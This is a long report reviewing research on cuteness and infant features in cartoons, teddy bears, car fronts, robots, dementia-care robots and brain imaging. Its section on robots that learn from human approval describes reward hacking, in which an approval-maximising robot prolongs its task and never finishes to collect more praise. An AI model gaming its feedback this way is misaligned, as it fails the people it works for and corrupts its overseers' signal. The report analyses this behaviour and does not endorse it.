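A cartoon mouse has no needs, so people who find it cute cannot be responding to them, and any care they give it is a false positive. A pug that struggles to breathe does need help, whatever first attracted its owner. People also design cartoons and toys, whereas nobody designed the gulls and macaques, so changes in these designs over time may show what people like.

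### Mickey Mouse

In *Steamboat Willie*, his 1928 debut, Mickey Mouse squeezes a duck until it honks and plays a cow's teeth like a xylophone. The Harvard biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Mickey Mouse Meets Konrad Lorenz*, an essay written soon after the character's fiftieth birthday, that Mickey had come to look younger as he became much better behaved.

Gould used calipers to measure three versions of Mickey Mouse, from the early 1930s, 1947 and Gould's own time. All three measures increased steadily from the earliest version to the latest.

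| Measurement | Early 1930s | Late 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Eye height ÷ head length | 27% | 42% |
| Head length ÷ body length | 42.7% | 48.1% |
| Nose to front ear ÷ nose to rear ear | 71.7% | 95.6% |

The last row gives Gould's measure of the cranial vault, the part of the skull that holds the brain. Disney's artists always drew Mickey's head as a circle, so they could not give him a bulging forehead. They moved his ears back instead, which left more of the head in front of them. Part of the increase in eye size came in a single step, when the artists turned the whole old eye into the pupil of a much larger one.

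Mickey's enemies have more adult proportions. Mortimer, his rival for Minnie in a 1936 film, has a head only 29% as long as his body, compared with 45% for Mickey. Mortimer's snout is 80% as long as his head, compared with 49% for Mickey. But Goofy also has a small head and a long snout, and Gould calls him lovable.

The measurements show that Mickey's proportions became more childlike, but Gould had no audience data to show whether this made Mickey more popular. By Gould's account, Mickey was already a national symbol when people started writing to the studio to complain about his behaviour, so his early success cannot have depended on the later face. The artists may have wanted a harmless character and associated harmlessness with a childlike face. That would be closer to the stereotype Zebrowitz studied in babyfaced adults than to an urge to give care. Gould thought the artists had discovered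 Lorenz's principle without realising it, but he left open whether the response is innate or learned.

### Teddy bears and the people who buy them

Hinde and Barden (1985) found the same change in an unrelated character, the teddy bear, which strengthens Gould's argument. Their short paper, *The Evolution of the Teddy Bear*, humorously treats the toy as a species and draws on an exhibition at the Cambridge Folk Museum. The oldest bear there, from 1903, had a low forehead and a long snout.

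Hinde and Barden divided the height of each bear's head above the eyes by its height below them. This ratio tended to be higher in later bears (a rank correlation of 0.52 with date). Snouts became shorter relative to the head (−0.74), though they had stopped shrinking by the 1930s. A Winnie-the-Pooh in a Cambridge shop in 1984 was an exception, with a ratio of only 0.59, which Hinde and Barden jokingly connect with his lack of intelligence. Pooh had been around since the 1920s with almost no forehead. Perhaps people liked him because they knew him from the books, as Nittono's account of cuteness would predict.

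Borredon, Bulamac and colleagues (2025), in *Did Teddy Bears Culturally Evolve to Be Cuter?*, put the museum sample at only 15 bears and repeated the study with 250, made by eight manufacturers between the 1900s and the 1980s. They registered their predictions in advance. Foreheads grew (*p* = 0.002), and on average the eyes moved from above the middle of the head to below it. But the eyes did not get significantly bigger (*p* = 0.33), and the heads did not get rounder (*p* = 0.77). The researchers could not measure snouts because they worked from front-view photographs.

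Even the forehead trend was weaker than in the museum, with a correlation of 0.25. A bear's date accounted statistically for about 6% of the variation in forehead rank in the larger sample, compared with 27% in the museum. Borredon and colleagues suspect that exhibitions favour bears that suit present-day taste. They also suggest that heads may have been as round as people wanted from the start, since even the early bears had heads wider than they were long. Comparing toy bears with real ones would test this by showing how far the first designers had already rounded the head.

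Teddy bears that sell well one year fill more of the shelf the next, a process similar to natural selection. Hinde and Barden saw two differences. Manufacturers know roughly what sells, so their new designs are not random, as mutations are. A popular bear can also change people's taste in bears, so fashion may keep a trend going after the original preference has had its effect.

Morris, Reddy and Bunting (1995), in *The survival of the cutest*, asked who prefers teddy bears with infant features. Adults usually buy the bears for infants and young children, who still need care themselves. The researchers gave children aged 4 to 8 a choice between adult-looking and babyish bears. In *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), the psychologist Deirdre Barrett reports that four-year-olds chose the adult-looking bear almost two and a half times as often as the babyish one. Children aged 6 to 8 chose the babyish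 bear three times as often as the adult-looking one.

Barrett concludes that the teddy bear evolved to please adults, and older children who already play at looking after things. Her claim that very young children are immune to cuteness goes too far, because children aged 3 to 6 in Borgi and colleagues' study rated faces with stronger infant features as slightly cuter. A four-year-old could find a babyish bear cuter and still prefer to take a less babyish one to bed.

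Toy designs change to suit the people who buy them, so the history of the teddy bear is evidence about adult shoppers and only weak evidence about people in general. Bears' snouts might not have shrunk if four-year-olds had been the buyers. A more recent study, described by the psychology news site PsyPost, found a similar difference between age groups. Adults were more sensitive than children to babyish features in teddy bears, while children preferred rounder chests and bright colours such as green and pink. The adults also tended to dislike bears with exaggerated eyes, which might explain why Borredon and colleagues found no growth in eye size.

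### Car fronts with bigger headlights

People easily see a car's headlights as eyes and its grille as a nose, even though a car, unlike a teddy bear, does not represent an animal. Miesler, Leder and Herrmann (2011), in *Isn't It Cute*, tested whether infant features would also prompt a cuteness response when applied to cars. They used greyscale pictures of the fronts of 16 cars, including Minis, Fiats and BMWs, with the logos removed. A graphic designer then made a babyfaced version of each by enlarging the headlights by 20%, shrinking the middle grille by 20%, and making the lower air intake 20% narrower and 20% taller to mimic babies' small mouths and fairly thick lips.

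For comparison, the designer altered 16 photographs of young adults in the same way, but only by 10%, because larger changes looked unnatural. In a test with 35 students, the alterations raised cuteness by about the same amount for cars and faces.

In the main experiment, students looked at either the cars or the faces while electrodes on the left side of their own faces recorded electrical activity in two muscles. The zygomaticus major pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile, and the corrugator supercilii draws the brows together in a frown. The electrodes detect this activity even when the face does not visibly move. To keep the students from thinking about their expressions, the researchers told them the electrodes measured skin conductance.

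Students saw each picture for five seconds and then rated it from 1 to 7. The researchers compared muscle activity during those five seconds with activity in the second before the picture appeared. They expressed the change in standard deviations of each student's readings, since some people have more active faces than others. The students first rated all the pictures for attractiveness, seeing each one twice. After a break, they saw each picture twice more and rated it for cuteness.

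After exclusions, 28 students remained in the car group and 21 in the face group. The car group rated the babyfaced cars cuter (3.75 against 3.49). When they first saw each car in the cuteness task, their smiling muscles were more active for the babyfaced version (0.07 against −0.10, *p* = 0.008), and the difference was significant within the first second. Babyfaced adults had a similar effect on the face group. Activity in the frowning muscle did not differ for cars or faces.

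According to the paper's abstract, the effect was stable over repeated exposures. But when the students saw the cars again in the cuteness task, the smiling muscle responded almost equally to the babyfaced and original versions (0.01 and 0.00). The response to the babyfaced cars had not dropped significantly, but the response to the originals had risen to nearly the same level. Miesler and colleagues suggest that babyfaced designs may have an advantage only when people see them for the first time, but that cannot be quite right, because the students had already seen every car twice in the attractiveness task.

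In that earlier task, the alterations had no significant effect on attractiveness ratings or on either muscle. The response therefore seems to depend on what people are looking for, which fits poorly with the idea that infant features trigger it automatically. Miesler and colleagues acknowledge that asking about cuteness may have made the students think of it. A student who has just decided that a car is cute might smile slightly for that reason. When the researchers excluded 11 students who might have guessed the purpose of the study, the pattern was the same but some results were no longer significant.

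The experiment measured pleasure but not care. The smiling muscle also responds to jokes and good news, and nobody asked the students whether they wanted to look after a car. Most students did not visibly smile. A muscle twitch too small to see has no downside for a person, so by the earlier calculation it is the sort of response that should spread to objects.

To measure care, researchers could check whether owners of cars with babyish fronts repair them sooner or keep them longer. Miesler and colleagues cite Chandler and Schwarz's finding that people are less willing to replace an object when they think of it as alive. This reluctance is closer to care, but it depends on how people think about the object, and a car could seem alive to its owner without large headlights.

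### Robots that learn from approval

Some robots learn from people's approval, so undeserved praise can impair their learning. In one method, called TAMER, a person watches a robot work and marks its actions as good or bad. The robot builds a model of what the person approves of and chooses the actions it predicts will earn the most approval. People tend to be generous with their feedback. In an earlier study of a program learning the video game Tetris, 17% of participants kept giving it positive feedback although it played terribly.

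Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, tested whether a cute face makes this bias worse. They attached a tablet to a one-armed robot and showed one of two simple faces on it. The cute face had large eyes in the middle of the screen, and the control face had smaller eyes higher up. Fourteen participants each watched four recordings per face of the robot trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. For each face, two attempts succeeded or nearly did, and two clearly failed. Participants could press "p" for positive or "n" for negative as often as they liked.

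They found the cute robot cuter (4.0 against 2.79 out of 5, *p* < 0.01). On average, they gave it 2.65 positive marks for every negative one, compared with 1.71 for the control robot. This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.061), even with a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give a *p* value of about 0.12. The paper nevertheless concludes that cuteness has a "statistical impact" on feedback. The robot's gripper also broke partway through the study. The result justifies a larger experiment but is weak evidence that cuteness affects feedback.

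If the effect is real, a simple model shows why it matters. Suppose that each positive mark is worth 1 point and each negative mark −1, and that a share *q* of all marks is positive whatever the robot does. The average reward per mark is then

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1.

A ratio of 1.71 to 1 means that about 63% of marks are positive, for an average reward of 0.26. A ratio of 2.65 to 1 means about 73%, for an average of 0.45. If the feedback stops when the robot finishes its task, a robot that tries to maximise its total approval does best by never finishing. At an average of 0.45, a cute robot collects 4.5 points if it finishes after 10 marks and 45 if it wanders about for 100.

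Real people are more discriminating than this, but researchers have seen learning programs get stuck in such loops. The control robot would have the same problem, since it also received more praise than criticism, though cuteness would make the loop more rewarding.

Eggers and colleagues modified the program to randomly turn some positive marks into negative ones when a person's feedback seems too generous. In a simple grid game with two-thirds positive feedback, the standard program never scored above −18. The modified one did better, though it stayed below zero over the ten rounds they ran. But to decide whether feedback is too generous, the program has to compare it with the game's true score, and TAMER's main attraction is that it can work when no such score exists.

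Many participants also encouraged both robots, saying, for example, that the robot "is trying his best". Garsmeur and Baumard's theory of investment in learners would predict this response to a clumsy robot with either face. Lorenz's theory explains it less well, because the control robot's face had weaker infant features.

A babyish face does not always make people trust a robot more. In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, Barrow and Moore (2025) projected eight faces onto a robot head and showed them to 32 people. Participants rated how far they trusted each robot and decided how much money to risk on it in a game, knowing that it might keep everything they gave it. Faces with round eyes scored higher than faces with narrow eyes on both measures (*p* = 0.001). Larger eyes had no significant effect overall, and the most trusted face had small, round eyes.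 Some participants described the large eyes as "alien in appearance". Lorenz similarly thought that a doll's features could be exaggerated until it looked like a monster.

### Robots in dementia care

Some people look after robots. In *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants, many of whom spent time with robot seals, cats, dogs or babies. One woman enjoyed feeding a robot cat. Others became distressed when a robot cat meowed and they could not work out what it wanted. When a robot baby cried, a participant with severe dementia tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy, and another person said she could not breastfeed it.

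These responses are much stronger than a faint smile, but infant features may not have caused them. In the robot baby study, staff introduced the robot as if it were a human baby, and it cried like one. Caregivers in another study said that most residents knew their robot pets were not real, but often came to believe they were real when the robots moved. Movement, sound and staff behaviour may all matter more than infant features such as eye size.

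People who feed a robot cat may also sincerely believe that it is alive, in which case their care follows from a mistaken belief. Lorenz made the stronger claim that infant features move even people who know that a doll is a doll. A better example for him is the person who knew that a cat was a robot and still said, "the poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!" But the second half of that remark suggests that knowing still made a difference, since the person felt some sympathy and was relieved that nothing needed to be done.

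Wang and colleagues suggest that babyish robots in dementia care "might constitute a dark pattern", meaning a design that manipulates people by exploiting a known weakness in how they think. Lacey and Caudwell first made this charge about robots for the home. According to *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023), they argue that a cute robot creates a "powerful affective bond" that hides potential harms such as the loss of privacy. Wang and colleagues are more concerned with deception. They argue that an emotional response to a cute robot may override a person's understanding that it is a machine, if the person understands this at all.

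The teddy bear's history adds to this worry. A care home or relative often chooses the robot for the resident. A robot cat that appeals to the buyer may still make the resident anxious because it will not eat.

There is also a good case for such robots. Many studies describe people who became calmer, less lonely or more talkative, though most of this evidence is descriptive and only a few studies found statistically significant improvements. Many residents knew the robot was a machine and chose to play along, as adults do with puppets. Wang and colleagues do not object to this. They think deception becomes a problem when people do not realise they are pretending, but would accept even that if the benefits greatly outweighed the ethical risks.

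They also concede that the 26 studies cannot show which features of a robot deceive people. To find out, researchers would have to vary the face while keeping the sounds, movements and introduction the same. Until someone does that, the claim that baby schema in particular deceives people is plausible but unproven. Crying seems more clearly deceptive, because it signals a need the robot does not have. Wang and colleagues suggest that visibly mechanical features could help prevent false beliefs, and that staff should mention how a robot works when they introduce it.

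### What people expect a cute machine to do

A babyish appearance can also affect what people expect someone to do. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, the paper that compared two adult faces earlier in this report, describes three experiments with Chinese university students. Each student read about a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless a worker in a control room switched it to another track, where it would kill one. The student then estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the worker would switch it.

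| Who was in the control room | Students | Babyish version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person named Liu Guoguo or Liu Guo | 205 | 59.6 | 69.3 |
| A person with a babyish or a mature face | 307 | 55.1 | 67.9 |
| An AI system with a cute or a less cute avatar | 346 | 62.8 | 71.8 |

These averages account for what the students said they would do themselves, because people tended to expect others to choose as they would. All three differences were significant (*p* < 0.001).

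The researchers had expected warmth to explain the effect, reasoning that people would not expect a warm person to kill someone. Students did rate the babyish face and the cute avatar as warmer. But students who saw more warmth in a decision-maker thought it more likely to switch the track, so warmth cannot account for the result. Students may instead have thought of a babyish decision-maker as passive. Switching the track requires action, so someone who freezes and someone who refuses on principle both leave it alone. Researchers could separate these explanations with a dilemma in which a principled person would have to act. For example, if a colleague were about to sacrifice one person to save five and the worker could stop it, a passive worker would do nothing, while one who objected to such killings on principle would step in.

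The result for names is hard to explain with Lorenz's list of physical features, such as the forehead and cheeks. The name *Guoguo* repeats a syllable, a pattern that Chinese speakers associate with small children. Students must have learned that association, so a learned sign of childhood can shift people's expectations by about as much as a cute avatar does. The effect of faces on moral expectations is therefore weak evidence for an innate response, as is the stereotype Zebrowitz studied.

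As with the faces, the researchers used only one pair of names and one pair of avatars. They also did not check whether students thought the AI system made its own decisions or a person operated it. But a designer can give the same system any avatar, and the avatar need not reflect how the system makes decisions. People who use its appearance to predict its choices can therefore be wrong in whichever direction the designer prefers.

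## What brain imaging shows

People who rate a puppy and a baby as equally cute might be having the same response to both, or two different responses that they describe with one word. Ratings can't distinguish these, so researchers have looked at whether babies and things that resemble them activate the same parts of the brain. On Lorenz's view they should, at least in the first moments. If people instead respond to a baby because they know it is one, a babyfaced man or a puppy should produce a different pattern.

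Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood flow that follow brain activity over seconds, while magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the activity directly, in milliseconds, according to Scientific American. Neither method measures care. Activity in a reward area does not show that a person cares, because pleasant smells, tastes and touches also activate these areas.

Activity in a reward area is some evidence that a person wants to look after what they see, but they may only be enjoying the picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the area becomes active 80% of the time when people want to look after something and 40% of the time when they merely like it. If the two were equally likely beforehand, seeing the activity raises the chance that the person wants to look after it from 50% to 67% (0.8 ÷ 1.2), which leaves a one-in-three chance that they merely like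 it.

### An early response to infant faces

In *A Specific and Rapid Neural Signature for Parental Instinct*, Kringelbach, Lehtonen and colleagues (2008) used MEG to record the brain activity of 12 adults, nine of them without children. Participants saw photographs of 13 infants and 13 adults, each with a happy, neutral and sad expression, for 0.3 seconds each. They had to ignore the faces and press a button whenever a small red cross turned green. The researchers had matched the two sets of faces for emotion, size and brightness, and participants later rated the neutral infants and adults as about equally attractive.

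Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a reward-related area just above the eyes, rose about 130 milliseconds after an infant's face appeared. Adult faces did not have this effect (*p* < 0.001 for the difference). The fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces, responded to both infant and adult faces from about 100 milliseconds, but its responses to the two differed only from about 165 milliseconds. Kringelbach and colleagues suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex tags infant faces as important and then boosts the response in the fusiform face area. Excluding the three participants who were parents did not change the results.

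This is the main evidence for Kringelbach's claim that people respond to babies before they have time to recognise them. The response is almost certainly too fast for conscious control. But the face area was already active 30 milliseconds earlier, so the brain may have first sorted the faces into infants and adults and then responded to the category. The experiment compared infant faces with adult faces, so it cannot show which features mattered. Kringelbach and colleagues also say they do not know how far the response is innate.

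The *p* value makes the timing result look more secure than it is. The result comes from the eight participants tested in the more powerful of two scanners. The researchers also measured the timing in brain areas they had picked because infant and adult faces produced different activity there, and picking areas this way tends to exaggerate a difference.

*Selective attenuation of neural responses to own infant's face in early motherhood* (Vuoriainen, Astikainen and colleagues, 2026) did not find the same early response. The study used MEG to test 16 first-time mothers twice, about six months apart, as they viewed the faces of their own infant, an unfamiliar infant and an unfamiliar woman. The early orbitofrontal response did not differ significantly between the three faces in either session.

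Vuoriainen and colleagues suggest that parents may respond differently from the mostly childless adults in the earlier study, or that their own neutral photographs were less engaging than a mix of expressions. Repetition might also matter, because each mother saw the same three pictures 100 times per session, and a quick response to something important could fade long before the hundredth viewing. The researchers had calculated that they needed 19 mothers, so they may also have missed a modest effect. Still, if anyone responds automatically to infant faces, new mothers should, so the absence of a response here is a real problem for the idea.

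### The nucleus accumbens and the degree of baby schema

In *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women* (2009), Glocker, Langleben and colleagues reused the 51 faces from their rating study to test whether the features themselves affect the brain. They used fMRI to scan 16 women aged 20 to 28 who had never given birth. Each face appeared for three seconds, and the women pressed a button to rate it as not very cute, cute or very cute.

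Activity in four brain areas increased as the faces became more babyish. These were the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that is active when people expect a reward; the fusiform gyrus, which contains the fusiform face area; and two areas linked to attention and to decisions about rewards. Faces altered to look more babyish produced more activity in the accumbens than those altered to look less babyish (*p* < 0.001) and unaltered faces (*p* < 0.05). Activity in the fusiform gyrus and the accumbens also became more closely correlated as the faces became more babyish. Glocker and colleagues think the face area may detect the infant features and pass the information on, although a correlation cannot show which area influences the other.

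As in the rating study, recognising a baby cannot explain the result. This result is the best imaging evidence for Lorenz's view. Glocker and colleagues also suggest that the accumbens may explain the appeal of teddy bears and the Volkswagen Beetle, but they did not show the women either of these.

The evidence linking the accumbens to care is also weaker than it looks. Accumbens activity did not differ significantly between the unaltered and low versions, although in the rating study women's wish to give care fell sharply when infant features were reduced. If accumbens activity produced that wish, the two should follow the same pattern, but with only 16 women the mismatch could be chance. Part of the accumbens response may also depend on the task, because the women were judging cuteness as they looked. In the experiment with car fronts, people's smiling muscles responded to babyfaced cars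 only when they were rating cuteness.

### Why studies of mothers found no effect

Two studies by a Dutch group found no effect of the degree of baby schema on brain responses. The first, Endendijk and colleagues' *Mothers' neural responses to infant faces*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. The 33 mothers saw nine infants' faces in versions with high, normal and low baby schema, and none of the brain responses the researchers measured differed between versions. The second used fMRI and found widespread responses to infant faces, which again did not depend on the degree of baby schema.

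| Study | Participants | Method | Effect of stronger infant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glocker and colleagues | 16 women without children, aged 20 to 28 | fMRI | More activity in the accumbens and three other areas |
| Endendijk and colleagues | 33 mothers, average age 34 | EEG | None found |
| Second study by the Dutch group | 23 mothers | fMRI | None found |

Endendijk and colleagues point out that EEG picks up little from deep structures such as the accumbens. They also showed each picture only once, so they had only nine readings per version to average out a noisy signal. These are good explanations for the first result, but the second study used the same method as Glocker and colleagues, so the depth of the accumbens cannot explain why that study found nothing.

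The other explanation is that becoming a mother changes the response. A woman who looks after a child every day might respond to any baby, whatever its proportions. Kawaguchi and Waller note that the evidence on parenthood is mixed. *Increased child-evoked activation in the precuneus during facial affect recognition in mothers* reports that mothers and other women responded more to children's faces than to adults' in several brain areas, and that the two groups differed in only one, the left precuneus. The study compared children's faces with adults' and did not vary the children's features. The mothers in the Dutch studies were also older on average than Glocker's participants, so age could explain the difference instead. Scanning mothers and childless women of the same age as they view the same faces would test this.

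The mothers in the EEG study rated the low versions less cute, so their brains must have registered the difference somewhere, even though the study did not detect it. Glocker and colleagues' result could also be partly due to chance, since small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The conflict is therefore weak evidence that parenthood matters, and even weaker evidence that infant features have no effect on mothers' brains.

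Men may also respond differently. In *Attractiveness Modulates Neural Processing of Infant Faces Differently in Males and Females*, 16 women and 16 men viewed infant and adult faces. The difference in accumbens activity between infant and adult faces was larger in women, although both sexes rated the infants as more attractive. Even in women, the reward response depends on which faces are compared. *Regional Brain Responses Are Biased Toward Infant Facial Expressions* reports that happy infant faces produced no more activity than happy adult faces in the main dopamine reward areas of women without children, perhaps because both were about equally exciting to look at.

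### Stronger responses and better care

A larger brain response to infant faces does not always seem to go with better parenting. Endendijk and colleagues filmed each mother as she looked through a picture book with her own child, aged 2 to 6. Mothers with larger early responses to infant faces reported more tenderness and willingness to care for children. But those with larger late responses, which reflect sustained attention, were more intrusive with their own child, meaning that they directed or stimulated the child too much.

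Researchers associate the hormone oxytocin with bonding and care. If it promotes care by making babies more rewarding, it should increase activity in reward areas. For *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces*, Bos, Spencer and Montoya gave the hormone as a nasal spray to 23 women without children and showed them infant faces. The faces activated reward areas, but oxytocin lowered the response. Either oxytocin does not promote care in this way, or less activity can sometimes accompany more care. Both possibilities also make it harder to use brain activity as a measure of caretaking motivation.

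### Babyfaced men

Zebrowitz's hypothesis that people overgeneralise their response to babies predicts that a babyfaced man should affect the brain somewhat as a baby does. In 2009 she and her colleagues used fMRI to scan 17 people as they looked at babies, babyfaced men and mature-faced men. Each face appeared for a fifth of a second, according to Luo and colleagues.

The fusiform face area and the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, responded more to babies and to babyfaced men than to mature-faced men. The two areas also influenced each other more strongly when people looked at either babyish group. Zebrowitz's team found that other facial qualities known to produce strong brain responses did not explain the result.

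Nobody in the scanner could have mistaken a grown man for an infant, so this is good evidence that babyish features affect the brain even when the face isn't a baby's. But similar activity in a face area might mean only that similar pictures need similar visual processing. The amygdala is more interesting because it helps determine how much something matters to a person. It also reacts to threats and many other things worth noticing, so its response fits Zebrowitz's claim about impressions of character at least as well as Lorenz's claim about care.

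### Baby animals

Caria and colleagues (2012) showed seven men and nine women without children the faces of infant and adult humans and other mammals. Unfamiliar human babies produced more brain activity than human adults, adult animals or baby animals, according to a summary in *Baby, You Light-Up My Face*, a study of physiological responses to infants. The difference appeared in areas that prepare movements, in the insula (which is involved in emotion and bodily feelings), and in a network connecting the thalamus and the cingulate cortex.

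The researchers interpreted activity in the brain's movement areas as a sign that people were preparing to interact with the baby. Marc Bornstein, the senior author, described this in Live Science's *Baby Love May Be Hard-Wired in Human Brain* as a possible "deeply embedded response to reach out and care". But none of the participants reached for anything, and preparing to smile, speak or imitate an expression might activate some of the same areas.

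If infant features worked equally well on any species, baby animals should have produced the same activity as human babies. They did not, which counts against this strong version of Lorenz's view. The result is consistent with a weaker version, in which a puppy has fewer of the relevant proportions and so produces a smaller response. To support that version, baby animals would have to produce more of this activity than adults of their own species. People also have far more practice reading and responding to human faces, which could increase activity in these areas whether or not the features matter.

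### A mother's child and her dog

Stoeckel, Palley and colleagues (2014), in *Patterns of Brain Activation when Mothers View Their Own Child and Dog*, used fMRI to scan 14 mothers who had owned a dog for at least two years. Each mother saw photographs of her own child and dog, and of an unfamiliar child and dog. Compared with a cross on a blank screen, photographs of her own child and of her own dog both activated the amygdala, the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the fusiform gyrus and several other areas involved in emotion and memory. The mothers also rated pictures of their child and their dog as similarly pleasant and exciting.

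The main difference was in a small midbrain area that supplies dopamine to the reward system. This area responded to the child but not significantly to the dog. The fusiform gyrus responded more strongly to the dog, perhaps because dogs cannot talk and people rely more on their faces.

Stoeckel and colleagues suggest that the midbrain result may reflect the different evolutionary histories of the two bonds. But a significant response to one picture and a non-significant response to another do not show that the two responses differ significantly. The researchers tested whether species mattered overall or changed the effect of familiarity, and found no significant effect in any of the brain areas they had chosen. The pictures of dogs may have produced a midbrain response too small to detect in a sample of 14 women.

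The study also provides little evidence about baby schema, because the children were 2 to 10 years old and the dogs were adults, with an average age of six. Some of the dogs may have had long snouts and small eyes. The overlap is better evidence for Archer and Monton's idea that attachment, not the animal's face, sustains the care of a pet over the years. Photographs of unfamiliar puppies and babies would better test the effect of baby schema features.

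### Infant features or a particular child

Most studies of how parents' brains respond to their own baby compare that response with the response to an unfamiliar baby. Both babies have infant features, so any difference must come mainly from the parent knowing and loving their own child, though parents may also find their own baby's face cuter.

In *My Baby Versus the World*, Newsome, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) used fMRI to scan 32 first-time fathers about eight months after the birth. Each man watched silent five-second clips of his own infant, an unfamiliar infant, his partner during her pregnancy, and an unfamiliar pregnant woman, and rated how positive or negative each clip was. The clips of the women added a second comparison. A man's partner is as familiar to him as his child but has no infant features.

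The fathers' orbitofrontal cortex, precuneus and two other brain areas responded more to their own infants than to unfamiliar ones. The precuneus, towards the back of the brain, helps people think about what others are feeling. It also responded more to the infant than to the partner. Men who had reported a closer bond with their child and less parenting stress three months after the birth later showed a stronger precuneus response to their own infant.

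This might suggest that the precuneus responds to one's own child in particular. But a simple sum of two effects would produce the same result. Suppose that infant features add 1 unit of activity and familiarity adds 1. A man's own infant then scores 2, an unfamiliar infant 1, his partner 1 and an unfamiliar woman 0. His own infant comes out ahead of both the other baby and the partner, although nothing in the sum is specific to his child. To show a special response, the gap between the two infants would have to be larger than the gap between the two women:

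(own infant − unfamiliar infant) > (partner − unfamiliar woman).

In the invented example both gaps are 1, so the child has no extra effect.

Newsome and colleagues also trained a computer to use the pattern of activity across a father's brain to identify what he was watching. It could distinguish infants from adults and familiar people from unfamiliar ones, so brain activity evidently reflects both distinctions. However, the computer may have used other differences between the clips, since the researchers had filmed the infants sitting in a highchair and the women discussing a conflict with their partners.

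Other studies suggest that the individual child matters. In *Stronger brain activation for own baby*, parents living in a multicultural society responded more to their own baby than to others, but about equally to unfamiliar babies of their own and different ethnicities. In *Experimental manipulation of infant temperament affects amygdala functional connectivity*, women without children learned that some infants often laughed and others often cried. When the women later saw the "happy" infants with neutral faces, activity in the amygdala was more closely connected with activity in frontal and visual areas. What they had learned about a baby changed their response to its face, as in the training task that Kringelbach described.

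The preference for one's own child may also change with time. In Vuoriainen and colleagues' study, the fusiform response between 0.25 and 0.4 seconds after the face appeared was larger for a mother's own infant (0.31, in standardised units) than for an unfamiliar one (0.23). Six months later the responses were almost the same (0.20 and 0.19). Mothers may have become less preoccupied with their babies as caring for them became routine. But the researchers used the same photograph both times, so by the second session the child was older than in the picture.

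Wan, Downey and colleagues (2014) note in *The Neural Basis of Maternal Bonding* that studies of parents often disagree about which brain areas matter. In *Neurocognitive processing of infant stimuli in mothers and non-mothers*, for example, the fusiform gyrus was more active when mothers saw their own infant than an unknown one. Luo and colleagues list a study of ten fathers in which it was more active for another infant than for their own.

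### What imaging can settle about cue and target

Some of this disagreement is to be expected with small samples. A study that shows 16 people two kinds of picture has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.75 standard deviations or larger. With 33 people, the threshold is about 0.5. Many real differences in the brain's response to faces could be smaller than that. Studies this small can therefore show that a large effect exists, but failing to find a difference is only weak evidence that people respond identically to a baby and a puppy.

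Activity in the same place doesn't show that the same brain cells respond to babies and animals, either. Glocker and colleagues divided the brain into blocks of about 35 cubic millimetres, each containing hundreds of thousands of cells, so babies and puppies could activate different cells in the same block. Researchers could test for this using repetition, because brain cells often respond less to something they have just responded to. If looking at several puppies weakened the response to the next baby more than looking at several adult dogs did, that would be better evidence that the same cells respond to both puppies and babies. This effect would correspond to the after-effects that Golle and colleagues found in ratings.

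On present evidence, babyish features can affect the brain even when they don't belong to a baby, because the faces of babyfaced men produce some of the same activity in viewers as babies' faces. Features are not the whole explanation, because parents respond more to their own child than to another baby with much the same features. Imaging therefore counts against the view that the response depends only on proportions and the view that it depends entirely on knowing what one is looking at. Imaging cannot show whether someone whose amygdala responds to a babyish face would do anything to help that person, so researchers have to study this by observing behavior.

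## Whether care follows, and what happens to infants who lack the features

Lorenz thought infant features make people want to look after a creature, but this helps the creature only if people act on it. If the error-cost argument is right, they should be most likely to act when it takes little effort.

People look longer at cuter babies, but looking is the response that takes the least effort. Changing how one speaks takes only slightly more. For *Baby talk to the babyfaced*, Zebrowitz, Brownlow and Olson (1992) had men and women teach two tasks by telephone to 29 preschool children. Each adult first saw a photograph that supposedly showed the child. Adults used more baby talk when the child in the photograph had a rounder face, larger eyes and a smaller nose. *Do Babyfaced Adults Receive More Help?* (Keating, Randall and colleagues, 2003) reports that the baby talk made the children better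 at the task.

### Careful movement after cute pictures

Handling a baby safely takes gentle, precise movements, so seeing something cute might make people more careful. Sherman, Haidt and Coan (2009) tested this in *Viewing Cute Images Increases Behavioral Carefulness* with Operation, a children's game in which players use tweezers to lift small plastic parts out of holes without touching the edges. In both experiments, people did better after seeing puppies and kittens than adult dogs and cats. Scientific American's *Monday pets caring for babies and pets* reports that in the second experiment the cuter pictures did not strengthen people's grip or change their heart rate, so general excitement probably does not explain the improvement.

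For *The Power of Kawaii*, Nittono's team repeated the test with 48 students and timed them. Students who saw puppies and kittens between two rounds of the game improved by 44% on average, compared with 12% for those who saw adult animals. They also took 12% longer on the second round, as people might if they were being gentle.

But a second experiment found a similar benefit in a task that required no gentleness. Another 48 students searched grids of numbers and counted how often a given digit appeared. Those who had seen baby animals improved by 16%, and this time they worked faster. Those who had seen adult animals or appetising food improved by only about 1%. The researchers concluded that cute pictures narrow people's attention. Looking after a baby requires alertness as well as gentleness, so the effect might still have evolved for care, but the task did not measure care itself. *Exposure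 to infant images enhances attention control in mothers*, a randomised study of 101 mothers, also used a visual search task and reports a benefit from pictures of infants.

*Viewing Cute Images Does Not Affect Performance of Computerized Reaction Time Tasks* (Ziv and Fox, 2022) reports a larger online experiment, with 98 people and predictions registered in advance. In one task, participants pressed a key to match the word "left" or "right", even when the word appeared on the opposite side of the screen. In the other, they sorted shapes by two alternating rules. Participants improved with practice, but those who had seen pictures of baby animals improved no more than those who had seen pictures of adult animals.

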